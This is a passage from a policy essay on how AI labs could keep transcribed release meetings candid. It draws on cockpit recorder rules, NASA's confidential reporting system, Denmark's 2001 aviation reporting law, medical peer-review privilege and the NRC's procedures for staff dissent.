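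Restricting search has the best indirect support, since the Vietnamese experiment and the survey of imagined workplaces both suggest that people's reactions depend on who is likely to look. A lab could keep the transcript but exclude it from company-wide search and from AI assistants. It could also require anyone opening the transcript to give a reason, and notify the speakers each time. An investigator could still find out what happened at the release meeting, but a manager preparing a performance review could not casually search for everything the evaluator had got wrong. These controls depend on the administrators who run them, and no study has tested whether they make people in meetings more candid.

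All of these measures can fail if one participant runs a notetaker that the others can't see. That person's settings and the vendor's terms then control the record, which names the speakers and is available immediately. The others speak as though no record will be kept, and only that person can later quote from it. FOMC members were in that position before 1993, except that the Fed's staff held the record.

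A lab can ban private notetakers, block them on its own computers and ask everyone at the start of a call to confirm that theirs are off, but it cannot inspect a phone on the desk of an outside evaluator or a government official. Most people who run notetakers probably just want notes, so the lab can give them less reason to make their own by sending a reliable summary an hour after the meeting.

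## Legal protection for safety records and the people who report risks

Restricting access to a record no longer protects the evaluator once someone has obtained it. Aviation, medicine and the nuclear industry have therefore also limited how readers may use safety records, or how employers may treat people who report risks. Many of these rules let investigators learn from a mistake but stop employers, regulators and opposing lawyers from using the record against the person who described the mistake.

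### Cockpit recorders

The cockpit voice recorder is the closest precedent for AI transcription. It runs throughout the flight and captures small talk as well as decisions. For years it kept only the last two hours of audio, but a 2024 American law is phasing in 25-hour recorders on airliners.

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, from publicly releasing any part of a cockpit voice or video recording, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. The recordings are also exempt from freedom of information requests, according to the NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*. Even within the agency, only the recorder specialist, two office directors and the lead investigator are automatically allowed to listen to a recording, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit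 Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

Under the U.S. Code, a judge who has reviewed the recording in private can still give it to a party who could not otherwise get a fair trial. International rules allow a similar exception. EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006) quotes the rule then in force, under which investigators may not release cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation unless a country's judicial authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. The harm is that people may stop talking openly to investigators.

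Pilots have accepted voice recorders but resisted video. The NTSB has recommended cockpit cameras for more than two decades, and the main American pilots' union has opposed them. Pilots fear that employers will use footage for discipline and that viewers will misread a gesture or a glance. They also fear leaks, which American law cannot stop when the investigation is in another country.

In 1988, the crew of a Delta jet waiting to take off from Dallas joked about press coverage of another crew's recorded small talk. They were evidently aware of the recorder but carried on chatting. Their plane crashed soon afterwards, and the joke became public in the transcript. There seem to be no studies comparing how freely pilots speak under stronger and weaker protection, so the cockpit rules show only that a profession can tolerate constant recording if the law restricts how the recordings are used.

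### NASA's reporting system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline was United, and it had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

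In May 1975, the FAA started its own reporting programme. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, it offered a limited waiver of discipline, with exceptions for crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. AOPA reports that the programme had received nothing after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports because it also punished pilots, and suggested NASA instead.

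NASA had expertise in aviation but no power over anyone's licence. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to Billings. Both schemes offered pilots leniency, so the change in who received the reports probably explains much of the difference, although the union's support must also have helped.

According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify her, returns the strip of the form that carries her name and the date of receipt, and destroys the original. She can use the strip to prove that she reported, and NASA has no record of her name that anyone could demand. If someone instead raises a risk in a transcribed meeting, the employer usually holds the proof.

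The FAA can still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have had no other violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The number depends partly on how much people fly, and it fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA has sent out over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It cannot order recipients to act on them, but they often do. Billings reports that in ASRS's first quarter, NASA issued 130 alerts, received 108 responses and learned that action was under way on 70. More recently,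 Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking after an alert that pilots could misread it.

Those repairs are good evidence that the reports contain useful information, but they do not show how many accidents the system has prevented, which NASA ASRS itself calls "unknowable".

### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of its occurrence reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). Christensen worked for the regulator and does not give the underlying counts, but the drop is unusually direct evidence that people report less after an unwelcome audience reads their reports.

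Air traffic controllers also had reason to fear punishment, because prosecutors had brought cases against some of them. In 2000, the chair of their association said on national television that controllers were not reporting incidents in which aircraft came too close together. Parliament took up the issue and unanimously passed a new law in May 2001.

Danish law requires pilots, controllers and others to report safety occurrences and lets the state fine them if they don't. In return, someone who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined on the basis of the report. The exceptions are accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and an official who reveals one commits an offence. The regulator publishes statistics without names so that the public can still judge how safe Danish aviation is.

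The system opened on 15 August 2001. Naviair, which employs Denmark's air traffic controllers, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours, according to its account in the EUROCONTROL guidance. The table gives the main comparisons, including one from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

| Type of report | Before the law | After the law | Problem with the comparison |
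|---|---|---|---|
| All controllers' reports to Naviair | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year | Controllers had to report many more kinds of event |
| Aircraft too close together | About 15 a year | 40 to 50 a year | Rounded figures from Naviair |
| Operational reports, mostly from pilots | Not given | Up by more than 75% | A new form and a duty to report replaced the old scheme |

Naviair warns against comparing 15 with 980. The second row gives a fairer comparison, because controllers already had to report these events before 2001. Controllers also had most reason to fear punishment for these events. If the true number of events stayed the same, controllers had previously been reporting only about a third of them. More traffic is unlikely to explain the increase, since European air traffic dipped after the attacks of September 2001.

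The law changed several things at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of immunity from that of confidentiality or fines. Naviair also ran an extensive briefing campaign, because controllers initially doubted the promise. It now keeps their reports in a locked compartment that only its safety investigators can open, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The investigators may give management a reporter's name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or diminished competence. Naviair can retrain a controller or take her off duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment.

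### Did more reports mean more safety?

A rise in reports can make a safe organisation look dangerous. Naviair's managers had to accept that the additional incidents being reported had probably been happening all along. A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. When reports to an American charter-flight scheme declined in 2025, its organisers suggested that safety might have improved or that employees might have stopped taking part (AIN, 2025).

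The best evidence that safety improved in Denmark comes from cases of private aircraft entering runways without permission. After early reports drew attention to the problem, the regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002 and traced much of the trouble to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. According to Christensen, reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

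People may have reported more of these incidents in 2003 because the campaign had told them what to look for. The later fall is more encouraging, because a general loss of interest in reporting does not explain it. Reports from all of Danish aviation averaged about 300 a month in 2002 and about the same up to March 2007. But private pilots in particular may have stopped reporting, and the number of these incidents is small enough to fluctuate by chance. The law probably helped the regulator find and reduce at least one hazard, but nobody has shown that it reduced accidents.

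An aviation incident report also differs from the evaluator's doubt because a controller usually knows that two aircraft came too close, while the evaluator does not know whether the scoring script made a mistake. A form with a 72-hour deadline may not prompt her to mention a suspicion at the meeting. The Danish evidence is more relevant to whether an engineer would admit to accidentally switching off a safety filter.

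### Medicine

Hospitals have legal protection for conversations as well as written reports. After an operation goes badly, doctors may meet to work out why, and one may have to admit to colleagues that she missed a symptom. Nearly every American state has a peer-review privilege, which generally keeps the records of such reviews out of malpractice lawsuits. This privilege is the closest existing model for a legally protected release meeting.

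Courts do not always uphold the privilege. In *Virmani v. Novant Health* (2001), a doctor of Indian descent alleged that a hospital's reviewers had discriminated against him. A federal appeals court let him obtain reviews of other doctors because it found that the interest in uncovering discrimination outweighed the hospital's interest in confidentiality. Doctors who speak at a review therefore cannot be sure that what they say will remain confidential.

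The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 added a federal privilege for safety reports and analyses that hospitals send to outside bodies called patient safety organisations. The Act also bars hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith. The privilege does not cover a patient's original medical records, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. A judge can release protected material for a criminal trial after reading it in private, if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

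State law can limit even this protection. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's Supreme Court ruled that the federal Act had not removed that right, so a patient's family could obtain incident reports that the hospital had put into a system it believed was privileged.

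It is unclear how much these privileges improve candour. The lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared American states in 1999 and found no sign that stronger peer-review protection led hospitals to report more disciplinary action against doctors. That is an indirect measure, since a frank discussion may end in better training instead of discipline. In a 2019 report by the US health department's inspector general, 80% of hospitals that worked with a patient safety organisation said its feedback had helped prevent harm. But those hospitals had mostly chosen to take part, and they were judging their own efforts.

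Some hospitals now record surgery. The best-known system, the OR Black Box from Toronto, combines video and sound from the operating room with data from medical devices. Its makers disguise faces and voices and typically delete recordings within about 30 days. Jung and colleagues (2020) used it to study 132 keyhole surgeries and counted a median of 20 errors per operation, most of which nobody would have written up in an incident report.

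Staff who try such systems can come to like them. Van Dalen and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 35 operations in Amsterdam to help the surgical teams discuss their performance. Of the 81 staff who took part, 98% recommended the method. These teams had agreed to join a study designed for learning, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond if their managers imposed a recorder on them.

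Recording can also make doctors more careful. Rex and colleagues (2010) filmed seven doctors performing colonoscopies, first without their knowledge and then after telling them. Once the doctors knew, they spent about 49% longer inspecting the bowel, and independent ratings of their technique improved by 31%. The effect was clear, but the study was small and concerned manual work that a doctor can improve by slowing down. Neither the Amsterdam study nor this one measured whether junior staff became less willing to challenge a senior colleague.

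### Written dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead invites employees to put their dissent on the record and promises not to punish them for it. An employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence, while one who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. The evaluator's doubt before a release would fit the first procedure, and a warning about a model already on the market would fit the second.

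NRC employees rarely use the procedure for differing professional opinions. They filed 28 between 2004 and 2014 (NRC, 2014). The agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year and says that employees settle most disagreements informally. Nine of the twelve filers who still worked there answered a survey. All nine said management had heard their views, seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. The survey did not include filers who had left the agency, some of whom may have left because of how it had treated them.

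However, internal reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that staff feared reprisals, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. In the 1994 survey, 40% of respondents thought the climate for filing was unfavourable and 25% thought it favourable. One comment called filing "suicidal to your career". These figures appear in an internal study of reprisals that the NRC released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

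The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, and most of the increase came by 2009. In the 2015 survey, about 62% of employees said they would be willing to use one of the two formal procedures, and about 15% said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences, which is roughly one in eight of all employees. About a third of all employees thought that using the procedures harmed a person's career, and about half did not know whether it did.

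These fears may be partly justified. A 2010 audit confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings soon after filing a non-concurrence, but it could not establish that the filing was the reason. The reprisal study also surveyed people who had filed, and many of them believed they had suffered for it. The NRC blacked out the numbers because so few people had answered that readers might have identified them. According to Utility Dive's report on an unredacted copy, every respondent to the 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. These respondents and the nine mostly satisfied filers of 2014 are too few to show how the agency usually treats dissenters. But an employee deciding whether to file may hear of only one or two cases, and a bad one could deter her.

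The procedure has also been slow. The NRC's target for resolving a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, or more than six months, and it sometimes missed that target. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case will now work on nothing else, and a screening tool will rank each case by its importance for safety. In two trials on non-concurrences, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days.

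Former NRC officials had asked for something similar at a workshop described in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025). They argued for faster decisions and for effort in proportion to the safety stakes. A faster answer would suit an AI lab, which might release several models in the time the old procedure took. But screeners could misjudge half-formed concerns, because they have to decide how serious a problem is before anyone has investigated it. The evaluator's crashed test runs, for example, might look like a clerical matter. Two quick trials cannot show whether the new system will miss such cases.

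### Who receives a report, and what happens next

The FAA's failed programme suggests that people want to report to someone who cannot punish them. An AI lab could pay an outside body to take reports from its staff, as NASA takes reports from pilots. The body would need people who understand AI evaluations, because a vague or mistaken report is useless unless someone can ask the right questions. It should know who the reporter is, so that it can ask which runs crashed, for example, but it should keep the reporter's name from the lab.

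Engineers at a small lab might still guess who wrote a report. The head of safety at Finland's air traffic service describes this problem in the EUROCONTROL guidance. Finnish controllers knew each other as neighbours and godparents, and nobody wanted a reputation as an informer. Finland nevertheless lets the reporter's immediate manager see her name, so that he can quickly fix the problem she reported. Because this works only if she trusts him, a lab could let her choose whether to report to her manager or the outside body.

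Protection must also exclude serious wrongdoing, or colleagues will see it as an amnesty. In *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a report by the Global Aviation Information Network (2004), the psychologist James Reason writes that aviation organisations judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. An organisation can therefore promise leniency for most mistakes and still punish sabotage. A lab's exceptions might include falsifying test results and selling secrets, but should not include anything as vague as "poor judgement", which a manager could apply to almost any doubt that turned out to be wrong.

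Finally, people who report risks need to see a response to their reports. Naviair replies when it receives a report and when it finishes the analysis, and it briefs controllers twice a year on what it has learned. At a lab, this could mean telling the evaluator within a few days whether anyone has recounted the runs. If nobody replies, she may reasonably conclude that reporting was not worth the risk.

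### What an organisation can promise and what needs a law

Aviation companies have created some of these protections themselves. Alaska Airlines told its staff that it would generally not discipline anyone who took part in an error investigation, unless the case involved intentional disregard of safety, repeated carelessness, late or dishonest reporting, or crime. This policy did not cover pilots, because the FAA licenses them and the airline could not promise what the FAA would do. Airlines have protected pilots through agreements under which the FAA gives limited immunity to those who report to their own company, as NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains.

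A regulator's promise not to prosecute can also work without special legal immunity. Britain's aviation regulator long said its policy was not to prosecute honest mistakes that it learned of only through reports. By 2006 it was receiving over 10,000 reports a year, and only about 20 of those reporters asked it to keep their names confidential. New Zealand's regulator tried to punish only recklessness, but it thought pilots would not fully trust it while the law still made carelessness an offence.

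| Protection | What a lab or policy body can do itself | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on discipline | Promise in employment contracts not to punish honest doubts or reported mistakes | Stop prosecutors or regulators from acting on them |
| Independent recipient | Appoint an outside body and let staff speak to it | Let that body refuse a court's demand for reports |
| Limits on use | Lock transcripts and open them only after a serious incident | Keep them out of lawsuits and freedom of information requests |
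| Penalties for misuse | Discipline managers who search transcripts for personal criticism | Make disclosure by anyone an offence |
| Visible action | Set deadlines for replies and publish what changed | Nothing, though a statute could make it compulsory |

A promise in a contract is stronger than one in a staff handbook, which new leaders can usually rewrite. The contract should name who outside the company staff may talk to about safety, since the OpenAI researchers' letter suggests how damaging uncertainty about this can be. It could also include a duty to report like Denmark's. If everyone at a release review had to list their open doubts, colleagues would have less reason to see a listed doubt as a sign of incompetence or disloyalty. No one has tested this at a lab, and some people would probably write "none" to save time.

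A lab could also adopt the cockpit recorder's rules by recording release meetings, sealing the files and letting only two or three named investigators open them, and only after a serious incident. But the seal would not bind a court, and a lab that expected a lawsuit could not destroy the files as NASA destroys its original reports. A seal also would not protect a government AI institute's files from information requests unless an existing exemption applied.

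Only legislators can close that gap, but doing so would have a drawback. A broad privilege could have hidden the Empery transcripts, which showed shareholders what the official minutes had left out. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in medicine by protecting the analysis of an error but not the patient's original records. A law for AI labs could make the same distinction. If the model later harmed someone, the victim's lawyer could obtain the test logs and find the crashed runs, but could not quote the evaluator saying "I might be wrong".
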